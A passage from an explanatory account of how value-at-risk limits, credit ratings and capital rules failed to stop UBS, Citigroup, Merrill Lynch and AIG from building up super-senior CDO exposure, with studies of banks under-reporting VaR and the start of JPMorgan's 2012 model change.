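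UBS also reported positions net of hedges. If the desk classed a $1 billion slice as fully hedged, senior managers saw a position of zero, even when the hedge covered only the first $20 million of losses. A better VaR model or a switch to expected shortfall would not have revealed the remaining exposure if UBS had still used the same net positions.

A notional limit of, say, $10 billion on super-senior slices would have stopped the desk at that face value, whatever the slices' rating, VaR or hedge. UBS had no such limit for most of the businesses involved. Staff approved AMPS trades one at a time, and only after the desk had acquired the slice, so a refusal would have left the bank holding it unhedged. Given the volume of these trades, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought UBS should have reviewed them as a new line of business, which might have led to a limit. UBS was preparing such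 a review in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

Another part of UBS did have notional limits and still lost heavily. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash held about $30 billion of asset-backed securities in June 2007. According to the shareholder report, notional limits applied to this portfolio at all times, including limits by sector and issuer. The regulator's figures imply that the unit wrote down nearly $12 billion. (The regulator gives $21.09 billion for this unit and an internal hedge fund together, and attributes about 22% of the bank's total to the fund.) People set these limits, and those who trust an AAA rating will set them high.

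The low VaR also meant that the slices required very little capital under the 1996 Basel rules. UBS is a good example of what Acharya, Cooley and colleagues describe in *Manufacturing Tail Risk*. They argue that large financial institutions built up tail risk with too little capital behind it, and that this was the fundamental cause of the crisis.

### The search for more room

UBS's senior management took its risk limits seriously. Between 2004 and August 2007, it repeatedly turned down requests to raise them and rejected several large loans for corporate buyouts. The board wanted the investment bank to catch up with competitors, particularly in bonds, while taking little risk. Some managers told the regulator that the growth targets conflicted with the limits, while others thought there was room for an attractive portfolio within them. The super-senior business seemed to offer both growth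 and low risk, since it could grow very large without using much of the VaR limit.

UBS had several warnings about its exposure to American housing. Some competitors began to reduce theirs in the third quarter of 2006, and UBS's top managers asked about the housing market that September. The investment bankers assured them that all was well. The bank's own bond analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But those analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so a manager who read all their work might still have felt safe.

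The most direct proposal was to limit the total assets a business could hold on its balance sheet. Senior managers had discussed this since 2005. In early 2007 the bank's treasury proposed a cap on the investment bank's illiquid assets. In March a group risk committee rejected, for the time being, a request for hard balance-sheet limits and told the treasurer to keep working on a way to charge businesses more realistic prices for funding. UBS did not impose hard limits until the middle of the year.

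A reasonable argument against the cap was that, like notional limits, it ignored differences in risk. UBS also believed its other controls were sensitive enough, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission accepted that rejecting the cap was a legitimate business decision. But when a position with almost no VaR grows, its size may be the only figure that shows the change.

At the end of May 2007, managers of the bond business set out their plans in a "White Paper". They still expected considerable growth in securitisation (turning loans into bonds), and wrote that it would require substantially higher VaR limits and more of the balance sheet. They never presented the paper to the investment bank's management committee. A nearly VaR-neutral business could still need more VaR because the bonds in the warehouse had no hedge, and a small VaR per slice adds up across tens of billions of dollars.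 The desk went on adding super-senior slices during that quarter.

UBS's group executives relied mainly on stress tests. Stress tests don't have to be based on recent prices, but UBS based its scenarios on historical statistics. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, both its VaR and its stress tests drew on five years of "relatively positive growth". When staff ran simulations with harsher assumptions, the bank discarded them as unrealistic. Most reports projected only modest losses on American property. One report projected larger losses, though still a small fraction of what UBS eventually lost, and few people outside the risk department saw that report.

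The internal auditors came closest to identifying the central problem. While reviewing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an internal hedge fund that UBS closed in May 2007, they told the group risk committee how quickly the lower slices of a CDO could erode. The committee asked for a study of whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

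### The write-downs

The investment bank's leaders understood the scale of the exposure only in late July 2007. The chairman and chief executive received their first full account of it on August 6. The CDO desk had believed that it could sell its $50 billion of slices at short notice or buy more protection, but by then it could do neither on acceptable terms. UBS eventually wrote down its super-senior slices by $21.7 billion, about 43% of their face value.

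*5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that UBS removed its American mortgage exposures from its daily VaR calculation in the first quarter of 2008 and said VaR was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for them. The change cut its ten-day 99% VaR from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs. In the same quarter, UBS wrote down $19 billion on American property and structured credit, and its losses exceeded VaR on 11 days. An accurate 99% model would average fewer than one such day a quarter.

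UBS lost 20.9 billion Swiss francs in 2008. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* also reports that the Swiss National Bank created a fund that October to take over up to $60 billion of the bank's bad assets, and later lowered the limit to $39.1 billion.

### Did anyone intend it?

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank, or had knowingly taken incalculable risks "for the sole purpose of obtaining a higher bonus". It also found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The commission said the people who built up the positions trusted the bank's controls and believed it had enough protection when the market began to fall.

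Their behaviour supports this. The desk kept more slices in the second quarter of 2007, when the housing market was already in trouble, and its managers considered asking for higher limits to keep still more. Traders hiding a danger they understood would have had good reason to avoid the attention such a request would bring. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash, which had a different job and held different positions, made the same mistake about AAA securities. The AAA assets continued to trade at face value until mid-2007, so market prices showed no obvious sign of trouble.

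According to the shareholder report's conclusions on pay, reprinted in *UBS and the pay problem* (2008), UBS did not distinguish between profit from a trader's skill and profit from the bank's cheap funding, so anyone who used that funding for a carry trade could earn a bonus on it. The bank measured bonuses against revenue after staff costs, with no formal allowance for whether the earnings would last. The report acknowledges that the desk had an incentive to build up mezzanine CDOs for their higher fees and to choose AMPS protection because it was cheaper. It found no special pay arrangements for the subprime businesses, so the traders' limited liability described earlier came from the bank's ordinary pay terms.

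In its October 2008 findings, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) mainly blamed organisational weaknesses and poor risk assessment, in an exceptional market. Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS* treats pay as the main cause. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since pay helps explain why the position grew so large and weak controls explain why nobody stopped it.

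Neither explanation requires traders to have known that the hedge was inadequate. A statistical study indicated that 2% protection was enough. A desk that relied on the study could book a higher profit at once, whether or not its traders believed the result, while a desk that doubted it would have had to pay for full insurance and report less. Rupert Jolley, who led UBS's internal investigation, told The Economist that people had given assurances about risk in good faith. The magazine added that they had a clear incentive to set aside doubts while revenue was rising.

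The finding of good faith has limits. The regulator made its own inquiries and questioned the people responsible, but built on UBS's investigation. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* reports that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared that investigation, with help from outside law firms and accountants. They did not set out to establish whether individual managers were responsible. The regulator's full report is confidential, and its published wording is narrow, since a bonus is only one of several reasons a manager could take a risk despite suspecting a danger.

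The investors' lawsuit in the United States went further, alleging that UBS employees understood how the bank could "make aggressive bets while operating within the risk controls". If so, the tail risk was hidden deliberately. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in 2014, before any trial. The court considered whether the complaint made a strong enough case that executives had deceived investors, and held that poor business judgment, even if motivated by money, did not amount to recklessness. It did not decide what the traders knew. UBS later chose not to sue its former top managers, partly because, according to Private Banker International, it feared bad publicity abroad.

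The Swiss regulator ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess or limit the risk of the securities it kept. The ruling did not require proof of intent. The regulator took no action against the managers still in office. It called the large cash payments to some managers who had left the investment bank "irritating", though their contracts entitled them to the money.

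## Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, AIG and Goldman Sachs

Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG took on much the same super-senior risk as UBS, but VaR explains less of what happened to them. Citigroup had a notional limit on its super-senior slices, and AIG relied on a forecast of defaults. At all three firms, high credit ratings and capital rules that required little or no reserve seem to have mattered more than any VaR limit. Goldman Sachs was also a large dealer in mortgage securities, but it began to cut its exposure in December 2006, while it could still sell or hedge.

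### Citigroup's liquidity puts

A CDO usually pays for its bonds by selling long-term debt. Citigroup's CDO desk, which its co-head Nestor Dominguez remembered as "eight guys and a Bloomberg" terminal, copied a cheaper method from Goldman Sachs and the German bank WestLB. It funded the top slice with commercial paper, which is debt due within days or weeks, so the CDO had to keep finding buyers for new paper. *The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, describes how Citibank, the group's main bank, covered this risk by promising to buy the paper itself if nobody else would, or if the CDO's borrowing cost rose by a set amount.

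Bankers called this promise a liquidity put. Like the option seller described earlier, Citibank earned a small yearly fee and had to buy when everyone else refused to.

Citigroup's committee for new products judged the puts to be low-risk. It considered whether the bonds inside the CDOs might default, but not whether the whole market for the paper might freeze. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2010), which supervised Citibank, management thought a loss extremely remote because the puts covered only the top slice, which ranked above the highest AAA rating, and investors could use them only if liquidity ran short, not if the bonds went bad.

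That last condition gave little protection. Investors who suspect that bonds have gone bad stop lending against them, so a credit problem becomes a liquidity problem for the bank. According to the OCC, the first CDOs with puts held only high-quality securities, but the industry later added riskier subprime bonds, and the top slices kept their ratings.

The capital rules at first let Citigroup use its own models to decide how much capital the puts needed, and those models estimated only a remote chance of having to pay. A later rule imposed a small capital charge. If the charge was $2 million on a $1 billion put that earned $1 million a year (invented figures), the put would return 50% a year on the capital behind it, and the bank might one day have to find $1 billion in cash. A VaR limit would probably not have helped, because VaR does not measure liquidity risk, as the head of RiskMetrics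 acknowledged to Nocera.

The CDO desk belonged to Citigroup's investment bank and earned a structuring fee on each CDO. Citibank backed the puts, so the desk would not have to find the cash if they were exercised. This was "a potential conflict of interest", according to an unsigned internal document, because underpricing the put made it easier to sell the rest of the CDO and collect the fee. The document's writer also questioned paying the desk's traders for new deals without regard to later losses. Citigroup's Financial Control Group also criticised the price of the puts because it did not account for the possible demand for cash.

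### What Citigroup's notional limit did

Citigroup had a notional limit on its super-senior business, while UBS had none on most of its own. Barnes (2010), who had managed market risk for Citigroup's credit traders, explained in *Testimony of Murray Barnes Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that the limit included the slices behind the liquidity puts. Citibank's treasury set a separate cap on the puts. After one exception to that cap, the New York desk stopped writing them, and the total came to about $25 billion.

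The OCC reports that Citigroup's London desk built up super-senior exposure in 2006 and early 2007, reportedly after a limit had stopped the business in New York. The desk made synthetic CDOs, which consist of credit default swaps instead of bonds. It sold the lower slices to clients and kept the top ones. About $6 billion of this exposure was in Citibank, and more was in a London affiliate. In late 2007, the bank reported much larger amounts than the OCC had seen on risk reports earlier that year.

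This could have happened without anyone deliberately evading the limit. Shareholders were complaining about Citigroup's weak share price, management had chosen to expand both kinds of CDO, and London still had room under the limit after New York had run out.

Examiners had looked at Citibank's structured credit business in London before most of this growth. Vourvoulias (2005), in *Citibank London Correlation Book*, warned that a change in market liquidity or an error in the models could considerably damage the business's results, but did not single out mortgages. Sexton (2005), in *Citibank European Structured Credit Derivatives*, covered the business's limits, VaR and stress tests for the New York Fed at the same time.

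Citigroup also had no useful market price for its super-senior slices. Barnes testified that until June 30, 2007, the bank valued them by comparison with newly issued AAA slices and so generally carried them at cost. Such steady prices would have kept VaR low, as at UBS. Barnes's department also ran stress tests, but it took the assumptions from historical data, and he conceded that some of them were too mild. He said people commonly believed that house prices could not fall by anywhere near the 30% or more that they did.

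The desk checked its bonds for scandals at lenders more than for quality. In an interview summarised in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Memorandum for the Record* (2010), Dominguez said that his staff asked the bank's mortgage traders about proposed bonds about forty to sixty times per deal, to learn of fraud or other sudden trouble at a lender. The traders never told them not to buy a bond because of fraud. The desk did not discuss lending standards and looked at prices and yields instead, so it would have missed the problem if the market misjudged a bond.

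On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. Its board saw a figure of $55 billion, according to questions that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) later put to Robert Rubin, a senior director. The larger figure added $16 billion of super-senior slices that the bank held directly and $27 billion behind liquidity puts and similar promises (the parts sum to $56 billion because of rounding). The public figure left out these two holdings, which made up more than three quarters of the exposure and which almost everyone at the bank considered safe.

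Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until 2007, told the commission that he had not known of the build-up. According to HousingWire, he added that "$40 billion of AAA rated, zero risk paper" on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention. His account is plausible, but it also served his interests.

American Banker's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* reports that Citigroup took about $25 billion of the CDOs' commercial-paper assets onto its balance sheet in December 2007 instead of letting investors exercise the puts. The bank lost $30 billion on super-senior CDOs over six quarters, according to Mother Jones' *Citi’s Fallen Gurus Repent*. Its total write-downs on loans and investments passed $130 billion by the end of 2009, and the US government put in $45 billion of new capital, according to Wilmarth's *Citigroup* (2014).

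### Merrill Lynch keeps its own top slices

For a time, banks could pay AIG to insure the top slices of their CDOs. AIG began to slow this business around the time house prices peaked. *The Madness*, a later chapter of the same Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report, describes how the banks that arranged CDOs increasingly kept the top slices themselves, when the CDO market could have shrunk instead.

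Merrill Lynch created the most mortgage CDOs, so it had the most top slices to keep. It created $38.9 billion of them in 2006, against $21.3 billion at Morgan Stanley, the next largest, according to commission figures quoted in Wall Street on Parade's *The Criminal Case Against Merrill Lynch*. Merrill also put lower slices that it could not easily sell into other CDOs of its own, but each new CDO produced another top slice that someone had to hold.

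In 2007, banks hurried to sell or hedge their remaining subprime securities. Merrill, Citigroup and UBS had to keep more and more super-senior slices as buyers disappeared. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that many bankers apparently still believed these slices would hold up.

Merrill's CDO exposure reached $30.4 billion, a figure that "startled" its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, according to HousingWire's account of the commission's interviews and documents. O'Neal had pushed the firm to take more risk because he thought it was falling behind its rivals. The documents show that top officials knew of the exposure and did not disclose it to investors. The CDO slices' AAA rating probably did more than any VaR limit to let the position grow. The commission found that Merrill, like Citigroup and AIG, held these slices with little or no capital behind them.

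The strongest hint of deliberate hiding in any of these cases comes from Merrill. In *Crash of the Titans*, the journalist Greg Farrell writes that traders called the portfolio the "Voldemort Book", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid, and that colleagues discouraged mentioning it. InvestmentNews' *The cause of Merrill's downfall* summarises his account. But he also says Merrill accumulated the portfolio after investors began to shun mortgage securities in 2007. If he is right, the traders were avoiding talk of a position they could no longer sell, rather than building it in secret to exploit a risk limit.

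The losses on these slices ended Merrill's 94 years as an independent firm. Bank of America bought it and then needed government support. Taleb later showed students a chart of what he called "a Stan O'Neal trade", which earns slow, steady profits and then loses a huge amount at once.

### AIG and the cash it might have to hand over

AIG Financial Products, a unit of what was then the world's largest insurer by market value, sold credit default swaps on super-senior slices for a small yearly premium. Balson and Rausser (2016), in *Pretrade and risk-based clearing*, describe the value of such a swap to its seller in roughly this form:

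V = P − p × L.

AIG's executives treated the probability that a super-senior slice would default as zero. Under that assumption, the amount the seller would owe after a default does not matter, and the full present value of the premiums on each new swap looks like profit.

The unit's model, designed with the help of the Yale finance professor Gary Gorton, indicated with more than 99% confidence that the safest slices would cause no realised economic loss. This was close to a VaR of zero, but calculated from defaults over the life of the contract instead of daily price changes. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of defaults would have left out the cost of collateral, the cash or securities that the buyer holds as a guarantee. AIG had agreed to hand over collateral whenever the insured slice fell in value or rating agencies downgraded AIG itself.

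In a hypothetical example, AIG earns $1 million a year from a swap on a $1 billion slice. AIG must hand over the full amount of any fall in the slice's market value, and every borrower's payment eventually reaches the slice.

| Stage | Market value of the slice ($ million) | Losses from default ($ million) | Collateral AIG must have handed over ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG sells the swap | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
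| Investors become nervous | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Hardly anyone will buy | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| The slice pays off in full | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A model of eventual defaults shows zero at every stage. Yet at the third stage AIG needs $400 million in cash, or $20 billion if it has fifty such swaps. If it cannot find the money, it never reaches the fourth stage. The need for cash may also lead to a downgrade, which lets customers demand more collateral.

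Citibank had taken on super-senior slices through its liquidity puts. In 2010 the OCC wrote that these had caused large losses in market value, even though the securities had so far kept up their payments.

Insurance regulations barred the monoline insurers, AIG's specialist competitors, from paying before an actual loss, so they did not face early demands for cash as AIG did. The regulations also required insurers to set money aside for claims, but credit default swaps did not count as insurance, so AIG set nothing aside for them. It also made no provision for falls in market value.

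European banks bought swaps from AIG because a promise from an AAA-rated company reduced the capital they had to hold. The rating also meant that AIG did not have to post collateral at the start of a contract. Customers had reason to limit their dealings with riskier firms, but Goldman's chief risk officer said AIG "ticked all the boxes". AIG ended up with swaps on tens of billions of dollars of super-senior CDO slices.

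Balson and Rausser calculated how much collateral AIG would have had to post if it had traded its swaps through a clearing house that set collateral by VaR. They used an index of mortgage-security prices to estimate how much the swaps could lose in a short period. The clearing house would have demanded collateral earlier than AIG's customers did, and more of it at first, but the total by August 2008 would have been similar. They think AIG would probably have hedged or sold its positions well before the losses grew so large.

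The calculation is hypothetical and uses a single index to represent many different CDOs. VaR does well in it because the index fell when investors became worried, while AIG's default model did not use prices. If the index had stayed flat until the collapse, VaR would have given no early warning either.

The unit set aside a fixed share of new earnings for bonuses, so its staff, like UBS's traders, had good reason to sell as much protection as possible. Gene Park, a managing director there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the unit always tried to arrange trades that were "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium". His account sounds more like a sincere mistake than a plan to hide risk. The US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG, according to the commission.

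### Ten days of small losses at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs compared each business's actual profit or loss with its risk models every day. In December 2006, its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. Viniar, the chief financial officer, told Nocera that "it wasn't a lot of money". Even so, about fifteen people, including risk managers and the heads of the trading desks, met and spent three hours going through every position the firm held, along with its VaR and other models. The traders thought the market was likely to get worse before it got better. Goldman then sold some of its mortgage securities and hedged others.

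A VaR backtest could have missed the signal completely, because ten small losses may all be smaller than VaR. Goldman's check also used ordinary days. It could work only because Goldman recorded new prices for its mortgage positions and saw them fall. Citigroup's super-senior slices could not have produced such a run of losses, because they were carried at cost until the following summer.

But ten losing days in a row are weak evidence. If a desk is as likely to lose as to gain on any given day, it has about an 11% chance of a run of ten or more losses in a 250-day year. A firm with thirty such independent desks would see at least one run in almost every year. Most of these runs would be due to chance. A run is still a good reason to hold a three-hour meeting, because a false alarm wastes only a few hours, but selling billions of dollars of securities requires other evidence as well.

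Goldman's decision therefore rested largely on judgement. Its managers asked the people who traded the securities every day, got a pessimistic answer and acted on it, whereas UBS's managers had asked about the housing market three months earlier and accepted an assurance that all was well. Viniar said none of Goldman's models mattered more than the daily profit and loss.

Luck played a part too. If mortgage prices had recovered in 2007, the same decision would have cost Goldman some profit, and few people would have heard of it. The account comes from Goldman's own finance chief, who gave it after the decision had turned out well. Goldman was also always AIG's biggest customer for these swaps, so some of its protection depended on a firm that nearly failed. Collateral covers losses only up to the last payment, as Balson and Rausser point out, so a collapse of AIG could still have cost Goldman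 a lot.

Goldman stayed in the mortgage business, creating 27 CDOs and 93 other mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, worth about $100 billion in total, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report. Selling a risk protects the seller by transferring it to someone else. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged Goldman with misleading investors in one CDO by not telling them that a hedge fund betting against the CDO had helped choose its contents. Goldman settled and acknowledged that its marketing material had been incomplete.

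By late 2008 Goldman was fighting rumours that it would fail next, despite the early warning, and it became a bank holding company, which put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Viniar said that the firm had treated a 30% fall in every stock market at once as an extreme scenario until it happened.

### Why some banks held so much more than others

These firms attract attention because of their losses, so they are a poor sample for finding causes. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, estimated holdings at US bank holding companies from 2002 to 2008. They counted every slice rated A or higher, including many that were safer or simpler than super-senior CDO slices. Their sample excludes investment banks, which then included Merrill and Goldman and which did not have to report the necessary figures.

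Most banks owned almost none of these securities. The median holding was below 0.2% of total assets, and the average in 2006 was about 1.3%. Among banks with large trading portfolios, the average was 6.6%, including holdings in off-balance-sheet vehicles. Citigroup held about $201 billion, or 10.7% of its assets. It wrote down $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and all but $1 billion of that came directly or indirectly from highly rated slices.

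Before the crisis, banks with large holdings looked no riskier than similar banks on common measures such as leverage. During the crisis, the 20% of banks with the largest holdings had excess share returns about 14% lower.

| Explanation | What it would predict | What Erel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings are a by-product of creating securities | Banks that package loans hold more | Yes, and holdings rose with this activity |
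| Banks want to avoid capital charges | Large banks with costly capital all hold a lot | No, holdings varied too much |
| Large banks expect a government rescue | The largest banks hold similarly large shares | No, holdings varied widely among them |
| Executives have bad incentives | Banks whose executives gain more from risk hold more | No link |
| Risk management is weak | Banks with less independent risk managers hold more | No link |

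The last two results are weaker than they look. Data on pay exist only for top executives, so the study could not test the effect of bonuses for traders like those at UBS and Citigroup. Its measure of risk management covers how central and independent the risk managers are, but not what they believe. Barnes's department at Citigroup was independent of the traders, and the CDO business did not set the department's pay, but the department still accepted the view that super-senior slices carried almost no risk.

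Capital rules may explain why a bank that sold CDOs would keep the top slice. A seller can reassure investors by keeping part of what it sells, and economists usually expect it to keep the bottom slice. But a bank might need more than fifty times as much capital for a bottom slice as for a highly rated one. The bottom slice also tends to gain value when the loans are more likely to fail together, while the top slice loses value, so keeping only the bottom slice would do little to reassure buyers of the top slice.

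In the 2011 version of their paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches*, Erel and colleagues concluded that the evidence favoured reassuring investors over avoiding capital charges as the banks' motive. The later version is more cautious and rejects only the simple form of capital avoidance. The results would also fit capital avoidance if the banks that packaged the most loans gained the most from saving capital.

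Belief in the ratings helps explain why the banks that made these securities were willing to keep them. A bank that expected its top slices to fail would have tried hard to sell them while it could. Until 2007, Citigroup's London desk and UBS kept theirs by choice, and UBS bought more from other firms. The argument is weaker for Merrill's later purchases, since by then it had few buyers. Belief in the ratings does not explain the pattern alone either, because every bank could see the same AAA grade and most bought very little.

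On balance, bankers seem to have sincerely believed the slices were safe, and the capital rules help explain why they held so many. The two motives are hard to separate even in one banker's account. Dominguez told the commission that liquidity puts were "a much better trade" for Citigroup's balance sheet because of their high ratings, fees and low capital requirements.

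## Banks that computed their own VaR

UBS's super-senior slices stayed within a VaR limit because the bank's model assigned them almost no risk. A bank that computes its own VaR can also stay within a limit by changing the calculation instead of its positions. It might use price history from a calmer period, assume that its positions offset one another more than before, or replace the model. Any of these changes can be an honest improvement, so a lower VaR does not by itself show that anyone intended to lower it.

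The two methods look different in a backtest. Suppose a desk's daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million.

| What the desk reports | 99% VaR ($ million) | Average breaches in 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Its true VaR | 23.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% too little | 18.6 | 8 |
| Half its true VaR | 11.6 | 31 |

The put seller's position described earlier averages only about 1.25 breaches a year, however large its losses are. Counting breaches can therefore expose an understated calculation within a year or so, but it reveals little about positions whose risk the measure does not capture.

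Understating VaR can reduce a bank's capital charge even if the supervisor notices. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes a trade-off between saving capital today and risking a higher charge later. The Basel multiplier on reported VaR rises from 3 to 4 with the number of breaches, and is 3.75 for a bank with eight in a year. A bank that reports 20% too little and has eight breaches must hold 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 times its true VaR. An honest bank with a multiplier of 3 holds the same amount, but the underreporting bank saved a fifth of the charge until its multiplier rose. A bank that reports half its VaR needs only twice its true VaR even at the highest multiplier. The stronger deterrent is the supervisor's power to demand explanations and, in extreme cases, to stop the bank from using its own model.

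### Cautious figures before the crisis

Before the crisis, banks more often reported too much risk than too little. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) compared the daily results of six large American banks with their 99% VaR, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. If the models had been accurate, about 36 of the 3,640 daily results would have been losses larger than VaR, but only 16 were. At four of the six banks, the average VaR was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

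The few breaches were large and close together. Fourteen of the 16 occurred between August and October 1998, after the Russian default that also hit Lo's simulated put seller. At one bank, losses on breach days exceeded VaR by an average of more than three times the bank's usual VaR.

Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which forecasts volatility from the recent swings in a bank's own profits and losses and uses no information about what the bank holds. Even so, the GARCH model gave a lower VaR on average at five of the six banks, with breaches on about 1% of days, and the losses beyond VaR were no larger in total than under the banks' models. It did well because it adapted quickly. In the turbulent months of 1998, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had breaches, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20%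 and +30%. Regulators contributed to the banks' slower response by requiring them to use at least a year of data.

The high VaR figures had several ordinary causes. Some banks calculated VaR separately for parts of their portfolio and added the results, which assumes that every part has its bad day at once. Regulators required banks to add VaR this way across the major types of risk. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, added that supervisors penalize banks for too many breaches but not for too few.

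Some of the apparent caution also came from how banks tested their models. VaR estimates the loss on positions held at the close of trading, but Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks backtested it against profits that included fees and the day's trading revenue. This extra income can offset losses that exceed VaR, allowing a poor model to pass the backtest. For example, if a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million and no breach.

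Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two breaches in 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks, where an accurate 99% VaR would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and underestimating the benefits of diversification. Chen and Zheng (2010), in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, counted 47 breaches at five big Canadian banks over a period of financial crisis, against an expected 43.

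Begley and colleagues found a wider swing at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe.

| Source | Banks | Period | Breaches as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | 6 American | 1998 to early 2000 | 44% |
| Pérignon and colleagues | 6 Canadian | before the crisis | 3% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 in three regions | 2002–2006 | 14% |
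| Begley and colleagues | the same | 2007–2009 | 241% |
| Chen and Zheng | 5 Canadian | a period of crisis | 109% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 in three regions | 2010–2013 | 24% |

Over the whole 12 years, the 16 banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would give. A supervisor who looked only at that average would have thought the models were accurate.

### More breaches after equity falls

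If banks understate their VaR to hold less capital, those short of capital should do it most. Begley and colleagues tested this by checking whether a bank had more breaches in the quarter after its equity (its shareholders' money) fell relative to its assets. An accurate 99% model produces one breach in a hundred days on average, however much risk the bank takes, so extra breaches point to a fault in the reported figure.

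The sample had 497 quarterly observations, and the model compared each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter. A fall in equity of one standard deviation went with 1.17 extra breaches in the next quarter, about twice the average number per quarter. That is a steep fall, such as from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the extra breaches correspond to a VaR reported about 20% too low. The sample banks' capital charge for trading risk averaged $1.67 billion in 2008, so cutting it by a fifth would save a typical bank about $330 million in capital.

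A consistent lack of skill does not explain the result, because a bank that is always bad at modelling differs little from its own average. The crisis alone does not explain it either, since every bank went through the same quarters. It is harder to rule out that some banks were less prepared for the crisis than others. Losses would lower such a bank's equity, and its outdated model would keep producing breaches even if nobody had deliberately understated the risk.

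Begley and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They dropped 2007, the year markets went from calm to crisis, and the result barely changed. When they controlled for the previous quarter's breaches, a sign of a bad model, the estimate shrank by about 25%.

One of their tests used the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer breaches in the past three quarters can still hope to finish the year in the green zone, so it has good reason to be careful. A bank with four or more will probably land in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. The first group averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, whose models were probably more alike, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

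This evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. A bank with five recent breaches may well have a worse model than a bank with two. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality should not jump exactly where the penalty changes, and they found no similar jump when they moved the border elsewhere. But the yellow group contains only 24 observations, so a few bad quarters at a few banks could produce a jump by chance.

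The link between equity and breaches also depends heavily on the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with more than four extra breaches. Without data from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect in the full model is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern is consistent with strategic reporting, because capital is most valuable in a crisis, when new shareholders are hard to find. It is also consistent with models that were slow to react to changing markets. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found that GARCH beat the banks' own VaR during the crisis, as it had in 1998.

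UBS shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. It averaged 2.4 breaches a quarter, the most of the 16 banks, and had 25 in its worst quarter. But it calculated its VaR using five years of data from rising markets, and the Swiss regulator found no deliberate concealment. A researcher who had data only on the bank's equity and breaches could not tell whether it had under-reported its risk on purpose.

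A bank's choice of method is more direct evidence than its breaches, because a bank chooses its method directly. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' simulation methods, holding periods and lengths of price history, and found that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues also found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank's equity was low, though this result is only borderline significant. Together, the studies make it likely that the wish to save capital influenced some banks' figures. They cannot show how much, or whether the people who chose a less conservative method thought it was wrong.

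### JPMorgan's new model

The best-documented change of model came in 2012, several years after the crisis. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for other purposes. A team in its London branch also traded credit derivatives, mostly insurance against defaults in large groups of companies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and many recorded calls. (The traders' positions were so large that the market nicknamed one of them the London Whale.)

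At the end of 2011, the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank needs. The traders estimated that selling positions, the obvious way to do this, would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to a later letter to regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. On December 22, Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent the head of the office a plan to cut the total by $13 billion. Of that, $7 billion would come from changing models, including only $500 million from a new VaR model.

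In January the traders bought more insurance against defaults, which raised VaR. On January 16 the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. The office's chief risk officer told his superior that the traders were offsetting some positions, but that "most importantly" a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no significant step to reduce VaR other than changing the model.

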